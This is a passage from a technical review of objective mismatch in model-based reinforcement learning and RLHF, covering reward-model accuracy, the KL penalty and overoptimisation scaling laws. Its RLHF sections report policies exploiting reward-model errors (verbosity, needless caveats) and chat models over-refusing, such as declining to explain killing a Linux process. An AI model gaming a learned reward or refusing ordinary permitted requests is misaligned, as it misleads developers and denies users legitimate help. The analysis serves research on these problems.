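| Lower bound with the best model for it | log 5 = 1.61 | log 4.5 = 1.50 |
| Return in that best model, without the correction | 5 | 7.2 |

Maximizing VMBPO's objective leads to the gamble, while maximizing the lower bound leads to the safe action with either model. Eysenbach and colleagues found the same behaviour in a three-state problem where wind knocks the agent out of the slightly more rewarding state half the time. The VMBPO agent still went to that state and earned less reward.

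The table also shows why the learned dynamics become optimistic. With an accurate model, the bound for the gamble is only 1.04, the same as for a certain return of 2.8, so maximizing the bound would wrongly favor a certain 4 over the gamble. The bound is highest when the model weights each outcome's probability by its return, which gives the 8 a probability of 8/9. This optimism exactly cancels the caution that the logarithm introduces, and the bound equals the log of the true average. Without the correction term, the gamble's average return under this model would be 7.2, and a policy trained in the model would take the gamble.

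Eysenbach and colleagues prove the same rule for whole trajectories in a tighter version of the bound, but they don't yet have an algorithm for that version. In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, so there is nothing to exaggerate and the best model is the true one.

Raising the bound guarantees only a higher minimum return. As long as the bound is loose, the return itself can fall while that minimum rises, so raising the bound does not guarantee better performance, contrary to what Wei and colleagues write.

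The real probabilities $M$ are unknown, so the algorithm estimates the ratio with a classifier $C$. The classifier learns to distinguish a real next state from a predicted one, given the same real state and action. If it does this as well as possible, $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$ equals the correction term. In each cycle, the algorithm draws experience from the model, adds the classifier's correction to the log rewards, and improves the policy on the result. It then updates the model to predict next states that have a high value and that the classifier labels as real. It occasionally collects new real data.

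In a ten-by-ten grid world with random slips, this algorithm learned faster than ordinary Q-learning with a perfect model. The learned model skewed the slips towards the goal, which made the goal easier to find. In another grid, the researchers forced the model to make the same prediction for every state in a three-by-three block, which blurred the walls. The classifier detected the errors near the walls, and the policy went around them. Without the classifier's correction, the policy steered the agent into a wall, and it never reached the goal.

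But on continuous control tasks the correction term hurt performance, because it keeps the policy away from places where the model is wrong, and the agent should explore those places. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore dropped the term from the policy's reward, leaving only the ordinary reward. The model still trains on the new objective in this version, so the model and the policy again have different objectives.

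The simplified version roughly matched MBPO on three standard locomotion tasks. It beat MBPO on all four tasks of ROBEL, a set of manipulation problems with complicated contacts, and beat SAC, a model-free algorithm, on two of them. The researchers suggest that it did better on these tasks because its model was more accurate. If so, the gain is little evidence that aligning the objectives helps. Wei and colleagues, citing the 2022 version of the paper, summarise the results more favourably, saying that the method frequently beats MBPO and SAC by a large margin.

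### Optimistic and pessimistic models

Optimistic dynamics have a precedent in the reward-biased maximum likelihood that Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982. Other methods train the model to expect the worst. Wei and colleagues place them in the value-equivalence family, because they come from the same analysis of value errors, and take the reasoning from *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023). That paper splits the real improvement of a new policy over the one that collected the data into three parts. Leaving out discount factors, the improvement equals

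- the improvement that the model predicts, starting from recorded states,
- plus the amount by which the model undervalues next states where the new policy goes,
- plus the amount by which it overvalues next states in the recorded data.

If the model is pessimistic about the states the new policy visits and optimistic about those the old policy visits, the last two parts are positive. The model then underestimates the new policy and overestimates the old one, so a new policy that still scores higher in the model must also be better in the real environment. According to Wei and colleagues, LAMPS, the paper's algorithm, trains its model toward both biases at once and improves the policy starting from recorded states. It reached higher returns than MBPO with fewer real steps on four MuJoCo tasks.

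*RAMBO-RL* (2022) is meant for offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Its model maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log\hat M(s'|s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat M}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The first term, the likelihood, fits the model to the data, and the second trains it to predict bad outcomes for whatever the current policy does. Where data are plentiful, the likelihood dominates and the model stays accurate. Where data are missing, only the second term shapes the model's predictions, so the policy learns to avoid those regions.

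RAMBO did best overall against other offline methods on four MuJoCo tasks with datasets of varying quality, and clearly beat the other model-based methods on AntMaze, a harder task in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The constant $\lambda$ matters a great deal. If it is high enough to keep the model accurate on the data, the resulting policy can in theory compete with any policy the dataset covers.

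Whether a model should be optimistic or pessimistic depends on whether the agent can test its predictions by collecting new data. An optimistic model leads the agent towards possible rewards, and if they are not there, the new data correct the model. This helps most when rewards are rare. An offline agent collects no new data, so an optimistic mistake stays in the final policy, and pessimism is safer. When the agent can explore, however, a pessimistic model keeps it away from unfamiliar regions, including good ones.

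### Differentiating through the planner

The most direct remedy is to adjust the model according to how well the resulting policy performs. This is hard because the model influences the policy only through planning, which can take thousands of steps. Early attempts changed the model's parameters slightly, planned again and measured the change in performance, which is impractical for a network with many parameters.

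Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, calculate the effect instead. Their method, Optimal Model Design (OMD), uses a network $Q_w(s,a)$ that estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The Bellman error is the squared difference between this estimate and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Write $L_{\text{model}}(\theta,w)$ for the error when the model with parameters $\theta$ supplies the reward and next state, and $L_{\text{true}}(w)$ for the error on real ones. OMD solves

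$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ L_{\text{true}}(w)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{model}}(\theta,w)}{\partial w}=0$$

The constraint requires $w$ to solve the planning problem posed by the model, in that no small change to the Q-network would reduce the error there. The survey by Wei and colleagues writes the constraint with the derivative with respect to the model, which would be a different condition.

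The two problems are nested, one inside the other. The implicit function theorem gives the effect of the model on the solution $w^*$ without retracing the steps that led to it:

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2L_{\text{model}}}{\partial w^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2L_{\text{model}}}{\partial w\,\partial\theta}$$

Suppose the model has one parameter, $\theta$, and the policy has one parameter, $w$. Let $L_{\text{model}}=(w-2\theta)^2$ and $L_{\text{true}}=(w-6)^2$. At $\theta=1$, planning minimizes $L_{\text{model}}$ and gives $w^*=2$. The second derivatives of $L_{\text{model}}$ are $\partial^2 L_{\text{model}}/\partial w^2=2$ and $\partial^2 L_{\text{model}}/\partial w\,\partial\theta=-4$, so $dw^*/d\theta=-(-4)/2=2$. The true loss has slope −8 with respect to $w$ at $w=2$, so by the chain rule its slope with respect to $\theta$ is −16. Raising $\theta$ therefore lowers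 the true loss, and at $\theta=3$ planning gives $w^*=6$, which minimizes it.

In practice, OMD takes only a few planning steps between model updates and replaces the inverse matrix with the identity. In the toy case, this changes the slope from −16 to −32 but keeps its sign. With many parameters, the gradient's direction can change too, but Nikishin and colleagues saw no benefit from using the exact inverse. They suspect it helps only close to an exact planning solution, which the algorithm never reaches. They also train on the Bellman error because training directly on the return needed more data.

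OMD's advantage is largest when the model is very small. On cartpole, Nikishin and colleagues cut the width of the model's hidden layers to as little as one neuron and averaged results over ten seeds. OMD still learned useful models, and one of its one-neuron runs reached the maximum return of 500, though that model predicted impossible cart positions and a nearly constant cart velocity. The one neuron in a maximum-likelihood model of the same size tracked the velocity, and its policy performed much worse. The small OMD models had higher prediction error than an untrained network.

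OMD also performed better when the researchers added between 16 and 512 irrelevant inputs. A value-equivalent model fitted to five random value functions failed at every level tested. Results from five runs on half cheetah also suggest that OMD performs better.

The paper supports these results with a bound on the error in the optimal Q-values. OMD's bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the likelihood bound with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which differ by a factor of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. This difference overstates OMD's advantage because its bound is based on the Bellman error, which already contains one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them exactly, and its transition probabilities are off by a total of 0.01. The likelihood bound is then 49.5. By the paper's own lemma, the same model's Bellman error can be as large as 0.495, which makes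 OMD's bound 49.5 as well. OMD has an advantage only to the extent that training on the Bellman error reduces that error.

Other differentiable planners use different optimisers. DCEM uses a differentiable version of the cross-entropy method, and Wei and colleagues report that it matched Dreamer on two tasks with about a tenth as much real experience.

### What these methods cost

TOM and *Mismatched No More* rely on a classifier to estimate a ratio of probabilities. The classifier learns from data collected by past policies, so it may be wrong about the next one, and the lower bound in *Mismatched No More* holds only if the classifier is optimal. Errors compound in DAM, a distribution-correction method that multiplies such ratios to reweight whole simulated trajectories. If its classifier overestimated every ratio by 10 per cent, the weight after 50 steps would be 117 times too large.

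In nested optimisation, the planning solution keeps changing while the model trains, so the model and the planner must learn at compatible speeds. OMD also tended to overestimate Q-values, perhaps because a model trained for high returns amplifies the planner's usual bias. It needed a second Q-network to limit the overestimation.

The original papers gave little evidence at scale. Nikishin and colleagues left image observations to future work, as did *RAMBO-RL*. ALM extended *Mismatched No More* to a model that predicts encodings, and it clearly beat SAC on five MuJoCo tasks with 200,000 real steps, a fifth of the usual amount. Its model trains by predicting the encodings of recorded observations, so Wei and colleagues think it is probably less tied to the task than the models of other joint methods. Researchers also rarely tested the central claim. Of the 20 main methods in the survey's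 comparison, only 8 were tested with a deliberately limited model or distracting inputs.

The largest drawback of training the model and the policy on one objective may be that the model becomes harder to reuse and inspect. Nikishin and colleagues found a learned model with deterministic dynamics that had the same optimal Q-values as an environment with random dynamics, so real data on those values cannot be used to distinguish the two. They see this freedom as an advantage because the model can be simpler than reality. But when an engineer is looking for the cause of a failure, a strange prediction may be harmless, and Wei and colleagues warn that correcting it could distort the values that made the model useful.

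It is less clear how well a model trained this way can be reused on other tasks. In small grid worlds, the optimistic model of Eysenbach and colleagues sped up learning on similar, difficult tasks and did not slow it on dissimilar ones. Training on many tasks may help more, because it leaves fewer details that the model can safely ignore. After training on 80 tasks and fine-tuning on new ones, TD-MPC2 did almost twice as well on the new tasks as an agent trained from scratch. Its developers did not check whether the model had also become more accurate. In another study, a differentiable planner trained on a variety of imitation tasks transferred well, but its model remained, in the researchers' words, "wrong yet useful".

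## How does the same problem arise in learning from human preferences?

In RLHF, a better reward model may not produce a better policy, and a policy that earns more reward may not do better when developers test the finished assistant. As in model-based reinforcement learning, an optimiser can exploit a learned model's errors. But chat assistants, unlike controllers, have no true reward that developers can check them against.

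### Three links

In model-based reinforcement learning, a mismatch can arise between two parts, the dynamics model and the policy. Lambert and Calandra identify three such parts in RLHF: the reward model, the policy, and the evaluation, which may be a benchmark, a panel of people or another language model acting as judge. For each of the three links between these parts, developers assume that a measure of one part rises with a measure of the other. Lambert and Calandra's position paper has no experiments of its own, so the evidence for each link has to come from other work.

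Training a policy against a reward model assumes that a policy that earns more reward is better. This assumption fails when the reward model gives too much credit to phrases that don't help the user, because the policy learns to repeat them. Lambert and Calandra cite ChatGPT's verbosity, hedging, self-doubt and stock phrases as examples. If every caveat adds a little to the score, the policy learns to add caveats to answers that need none. They also criticise the practice of using extra compute to find a "stable" training run in which the reward keeps rising. A reward model that easily gives a policy a high score may not track quality. Direct preference optimisation combines the reward model and the policy by training the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model, but it doesn't solve the problem of evaluation.

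Preference labels come from hired annotators who follow written instructions on a limited set of prompts, so a reward model that predicts held-out labels is not guaranteed to reward what users want, though developers assume it will. The instructions can also differ between training and testing. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers prioritized helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A reward model that predicted every training label correctly would still have learned the wrong priorities for those evaluations.

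The third assumption is that the policy's evaluation scores will rise as its training reward rises. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the mismatch but is the easiest to observe, since a developer can plot reward against evaluation scores. As a sign of mismatch here, they mention that trained models still needed prompts such as "take a deep breath" to get their best evaluation scores.

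*DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a language model for long research tasks, reports a clearer case. A version that skipped the initial fine-tuning on examples earned more reward in training than one that had it, but did worse in the evaluations. One possible cause is that GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses in training, while other models judged the evaluations. Among runs that started from the same model, however, higher reward usually went with better evaluation scores.

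### Over-refusal as evidence

In the best-known example from *The Alignment Ceiling*, Llama 2's chat model refused on moral grounds to explain how to kill a Linux process (that is, stop a running program). According to *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, Claude 2.1 gave a similar answer about Python processes later in 2023.

Lambert warns there against blaming the training method for these refusals. The system prompt also affects how a deployed model responds, and many chat applications add separate safety filters. The most important factor is the developers' data collection guidelines, which specify the balance they wanted between safety and other abilities.

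This makes over-refusal weaker evidence of mismatch. If annotators were following guidelines to prefer a refusal whenever a request sounded dangerous, then the reward model learned the labels correctly, the policy behaved as the labels favored, and the mistake was in the guidelines. The refusal is evidence of an error in the reward model only if the annotators themselves would have preferred a helpful answer about Linux. Lambert and Calandra do not report labels on such prompts, so we can't tell from their example whether the guidelines or the reward model was at fault. Verbosity is a better example, because they can cite research that found a bias towards long responses.

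### What carries over from dynamics models

Developers fit both dynamics models and reward models to a fixed dataset, and optimisation then changes the inputs the model receives. In the standard recipe, annotators compare responses that the language model produced before reinforcement learning, which then moves the policy towards responses unlike those.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimisation as a result of this shift. It argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. Ross and Bagnell had made a similar point about dynamics models, which do not improve with more data from the wrong states. The proposed method, which resembles those that reweight transitions, repeatedly corrects the reward model to be more accurate on the current policy's responses, without collecting new labels.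 Training with this method reached a higher final reward than standard training, which stalled early.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early test of a reward model at Anthropic. Researchers wrote answers that looked helpful but were subtly false, and paired them with honest but unhelpful ones. The reward model badly misjudged some of these pairs. The researchers suggest this happened because it was trained only on text from language models and so had never seen answers like theirs. That explanation is plausible but untested, and subtle falsehoods are also hard to spot in familiar text.

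### What does not carry over

When a cartpole controller exploits errors in its dynamics model, it soon drops the pole and the real reward falls. In RLHF, the policy's reward is the reward model's output, so exploiting an error raises the reward, and the problem goes unnoticed until someone reads the responses. Lambert and Calandra therefore expect that many remedies from model-based reinforcement learning will not transfer directly. For example, Optimal Model Design adjusts the dynamics model to reduce an error measured on real rewards, which RLHF does not have.

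Asking people again is the nearest substitute, but their answers may not define a single reward either. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert discusses von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Lambert argues that the preferences used in RLHF satisfy essentially none of the axioms, because they drift over time and depend on context and framing.

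A group's majority preferences can violate transitivity even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each response one score cannot reproduce all three majorities, so it is misspecified in the same sense as a dynamics model that is too simple for its environment. Collecting more labels will not fix this.

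RLHF is easier in another respect. The reward model scores each finished response once, a one-step setup known as a contextual bandit problem, so its errors do not compound over environment steps as a dynamics model's can. The errors can still build up over training, because each policy update changes which responses the reward model scores. If developers later retrain the reward model on data from users of the deployed assistant, they add a second, slower feedback loop.

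### How accurate reward models have become

The accuracies of 60 to 75 per cent that Lambert and Calandra reported came from 2022 papers. By 2025, scores varied widely with the kind of question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. People checked labels only in the first stage, which gathered about 1 million pairs. Language models and a reward model labelled and filtered the rest. The table compares the paper's main model with an earlier Skywork model, both with 8 billion parameters.

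| Test | What the model has to recognise | Earlier model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The better answer in chat, safety and reasoning | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| RM-Bench | Small differences in content, whatever the style | 64.7% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | The correct answer to a hard problem | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| PPE Preference | The answer that people preferred | 62.2% | 77.3% |

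An experimental version reached 97.8 per cent on RewardBench and 79.8 per cent on PPE Preference. PPE Preference, in the last row, is the closest to the figures from 2022 because its labels record what people liked, not which answer was correct. Most reward models had improved little on it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared about twenty, and nearly all scored between 57 and 68 per cent.

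High scores on other tests can be misleading. *VRM* (2026) reports 92.4 per cent on comparisons from UltraFeedback, but a language model labelled those comparisons, and its judgements may be easier to predict than people's. RewardBench had also become too easy to separate the best models, so Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the harder *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower. Part of that drop comes from the format, because a model must now pick the one good answer out of four. A model that is right in 95 per cent of two-way comparisons would get three independent ones all right only 86 per cent of the time.

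### How far disagreement limits accuracy

No reward model can match labels that contradict each other. Lambert and Calandra call for research into the true upper bounds on accuracy, and a short calculation gives a rough range. For a given comparison, let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response. The best possible model always picks that response, so it matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability $p$. Two random annotators agree with each other with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If $a$ is the average agreement between two annotators over all comparisons, the highest achievable accuracy $A$ satisfies

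$$a\ \le\ A\ \le\ \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The lower end applies when annotators are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and the upper end applies when they are split in the same proportion on every comparison. Both ends assume one label per comparison, annotators from the same pool, and a model that does not know who gave the label.

| Labels | Agreement between annotators | Highest possible accuracy |
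|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | about 63% | 63–75% |
| Summaries (OpenAI, 2020) | 72% | 72–83% |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT, separate labelers | 77.3% | 77–87% |

Wang and colleagues quote the first figure, and the second comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). An accuracy in the low seventies could therefore have been close to the limit on Anthropic's data while leaving room for improvement on InstructGPT's. The calculation also explains how a model can agree with annotators more often than other people do. On a sample of 320 comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 study, the reward model matched the crowdworkers' labels better than the company's researchers did.

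The limit depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety, which raises the upper end of the range from 74 per cent to 81 and 79 per cent respectively. Some of the original disagreement was apparently about how to weigh the two qualities. Combining labels can also help, as in the 2020 summarisation study, where taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

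Neither step removes real differences in taste. Wang and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses, and found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 46 per cent of the overall comparisons, but their labels for harmlessness were fully consistent in 87 per cent of the examples. If half of the annotators want a short answer and half want a long one, a reward model that ignores who is asking cannot satisfy both groups, however accurate it is.

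A model that knew the user's preferences could in principle do better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of responses, one that met a particular user's criteria and one that avoided them. The highest accuracy any model reached in any of the three subject areas was 75.94 per cent. The main test withheld the user's profile from the models, so this result is little evidence about the limits of personalisation. The rejected responses also scored somewhat lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so a model could beat chance without knowing anything about the user.

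### Does RLHF need the mismatch solved?

Lambert and Calandra's central claim is that RLHF's potential benefits "will not be realized without solving the objective mismatch issue". But they concede in their conclusion that ChatGPT's success shows the existing objective is effective enough to justify heavy investment. The two statements are compatible only if "potential benefits" means everything RLHF could ever achieve. That reading makes the claim hard to test, because nobody knows what a system without the mismatch would do.

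It is too strong as a claim about practical benefits. Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with three different reward models, each of which matched only 61 to 63 per cent of the human choices in PPE Preference. The language model's score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, rose from 59.4 to between 71.5 and 74.8. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, its score started at 1.0 and never passed 2.0. Poor reward models thus produced a large gain on one benchmark and almost none on the other.

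Developers have also reduced some symptoms without solving the underlying problem. Lambert writes in his textbook that over-refusal has become less prominent as developers gained better control over their models, built tests for it and settled on a narrower set of harms. Retraining on user data helped OpenAI reduce evasiveness and verbosity in ChatGPT. Yet Lambert considers overoptimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious, noting that when a proxy score improves, the result on the real target can improve, stay the same or get worse, depending on the data, the objective and the evaluation. It therefore treats divergence as something to measure in each case.

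## What does the KL penalty do to the errors of a reward model?

The KL penalty limits how much probability a wrong score can shift, but it does not correct the score. An error on a response that the reference policy rarely gives does little harm when the penalty coefficient β is large, but when β is small, it can make the policy give that response most of the time. The penalty also limits real improvements, so choosing β means giving up some of them to reduce the damage from errors.

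### The best policy under the penalty

For any prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the learned reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*_{\hat r}(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one response scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of 7.4 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.2.

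To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for $\hat r$ and substitute the result into the training objective. For any policy $\pi$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_{\hat r})$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ and negative otherwise. The derivation of direct preference optimisation starts from the same optimum.

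The equation also gives the exact cost of using a wrong reward model. Suppose a developer wants the best policy for the true reward $r$ under the same penalty, but trains on $\hat r$ and reaches its optimum. Writing the equation for $r$ and comparing the two policies gives the loss, or regret:

$$\text{regret}=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi^*_r)$$

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) also treats the reward gap and the KL term together when it proves a lower bound on the amount of data a learner needs.

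With $e=\hat r-r$ for the reward model's error and $\hat\pi$ for the policy trained on it, the regret becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{-e/\beta}\big]\ \approx\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(e)}{2\beta}$$

The $e$ in the exponent is the reward model's error, and the approximation holds when the errors are small compared with β. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the regret, just as it doesn't change the reward model's training loss. Errors in the differences between scores matter in proportion to how often the new policy gives those responses, whether or not annotators ever compared such responses. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 under the new policy, the regret is about 0.005 at β = 1, and doubling the errors raises it to about 0.02.

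These formulas describe the exact optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

### Three responses and three reward models

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.50, B with 0.49 and C with 0.01, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The reference policy earns 0.49 on average, and a policy that always gave A would earn 1. The table shows the average true reward of the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty, for different sets of reward model scores.

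| Scores for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 (the true rewards) | 3 of 3 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1, −1 | 2 of 3 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1, 0, 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.57 | −0.04 | −0.97 |

With scores (1, 0, 0.5) and β = 0.5, the exponential factors are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 3.69, 0.49 and 0.03, which add up to 4.21. Dividing by this sum gives new probabilities of 0.877, 0.116 and 0.006, so the average true reward is 0.877 − 0.006 = 0.87.

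The models scoring (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, −1) have the same ranking accuracy, but at β = 0.5 their policies earn rewards of 0.87 and 0.12, with regrets of 0.007 and 0.76. The first model is wrong only about C, which the reference policy almost never gives. A and B, which the second model gets wrong, together make up 99 per cent of the reference policy's responses.

The reward model with scores (1, 0, 3) ranks only one pair correctly. At β = 2, it still leads to a better policy than the model with scores (0, 1, −1), because the probability of C rises only from 1 to 3 per cent. At β = 0.25, C's factor is about 163,000, and the policy outputs C 98 per cent of the time. Which of two reward models is better can therefore depend on β, but ranking accuracy is calculated without it.

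Gradually lowering β with the (1, 0, 3) model produces a small-scale example of overoptimisation. The learned reward keeps rising, but the true reward climbs from 0.49 to about 0.59 near β = 1.4, then falls, dropping below its starting value once β is under about 0.8.

Regret can be positive even when the true reward has gone up. A reward model that doubles every true reward, scoring (2, 0, −2), has the same effect as halving β. At β = 0.5, its policy earns a true reward of 0.98, compared with 0.88 for a model with the true scores. The regret is still about 0.04, because the policy has moved farther from the reference than is optimal under the penalised objective. Users lose something only if they benefit from the policy staying close to the reference.

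### Why a low average error is not enough

The (1, 0, 3) model is wrong only about C, by 4 points, so its average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.04. The (0, 1, −1) model is wrong by 1 point on both A and B, so its average error is 0.99. Yet at β = 0.25, the policy trained on the (1, 0, 3) model earns an average true reward of −0.97, while the policy trained on the (0, 1, −1) model earns 0.02.

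The problem is worse for rarer responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million times, and every other response correctly scores 0. At β = 0.5, a score of 6.9 gives the harmful response half of the new policy's probability. If its true reward is −1, this mistake adds less than 0.00001 to the average error. A test set of 100,000 sampled responses would include the harmful response only about one time in ten.

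The penalty does provide a guarantee of sorts. Suppose the learned scores and the true rewards each span at most $\Delta$ points for a given prompt, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error on the reference policy's responses. No response can then become more than $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as probable as before, which gives

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ 2\,e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\varepsilon$$

With $\Delta=2$, the multiplier of $\varepsilon$ is about 15 at β = 1 and about 44,000 at β = 0.2. For any fixed β, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but the error must shrink exponentially as β falls to keep the same guarantee. When scores are bounded, the KL penalty puts an upper limit on the ratio, whereas the similar ratio in Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for dynamics models had no limit.

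### How far a policy can move before it gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward rises and falls in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the language model's gold score.

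They measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. With the starting score set to 0, the gold score followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

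Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. The evidence for the best-of-N formula is stronger, because they settled on it using values of N up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so the predictions extended the maximum KL divergence from about 6 to about 10. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold at very small distances, because its slope goes to infinity as the distance approaches zero.

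The closed-form optimum helps explain the linear part of these curves. Suppose that, across the reference policy's responses, the true reward and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier example of equally noisy plans. Then, as β falls, the true reward rises in proportion to $d$, at half the rate of the learned reward, and never declines.

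Independent normal noise therefore cannot cause the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length stops helping.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so gold scores fell later. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance, and repeating the same data made no difference. The researchers tested only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

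Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then repeated it with several values of β. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, penalised runs had a higher learned reward but no measurable gain in gold score. This fits the closed form, in which the penalised optimum has the highest learned reward of any policy at its distance from the reference, whatever its true reward.

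In his textbook, by contrast, Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues did not find this in their experiments, though they warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. The algorithm they used, PPO, also limits how much the policy changes at each update, which may already have had some of the same effect as the penalty.

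The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. It always gives the same label to the same pair, and it has the same architecture as the reward models trained on its labels, so those models may share its errors. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what annotators choose and what they want.

Checks that use a different evaluator support the general pattern. Lambert describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2022 study in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score from the first model no longer raised its score from the second.

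*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve, but it must fail at large enough distances because a win rate cannot fall below zero. The study also found that penalising length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

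Collecting new labels during training should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a policy covers distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its gold score rises by an extra $b\,d\log k$. They assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from stage to stage, but did not test this.

### When a few scores are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the learned reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than exponentially. In that case, for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some policy has an average learned reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\varepsilon$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

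The proof works by moving a little probability to very high scores. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. A policy that scores above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases raises the average learned reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that scores above 100,000 in 0.01 per cent of cases raises it by the same amount, at a KL divergence of 0.002. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same two shifts each raise the average by 10, at a KL divergence of about 10.

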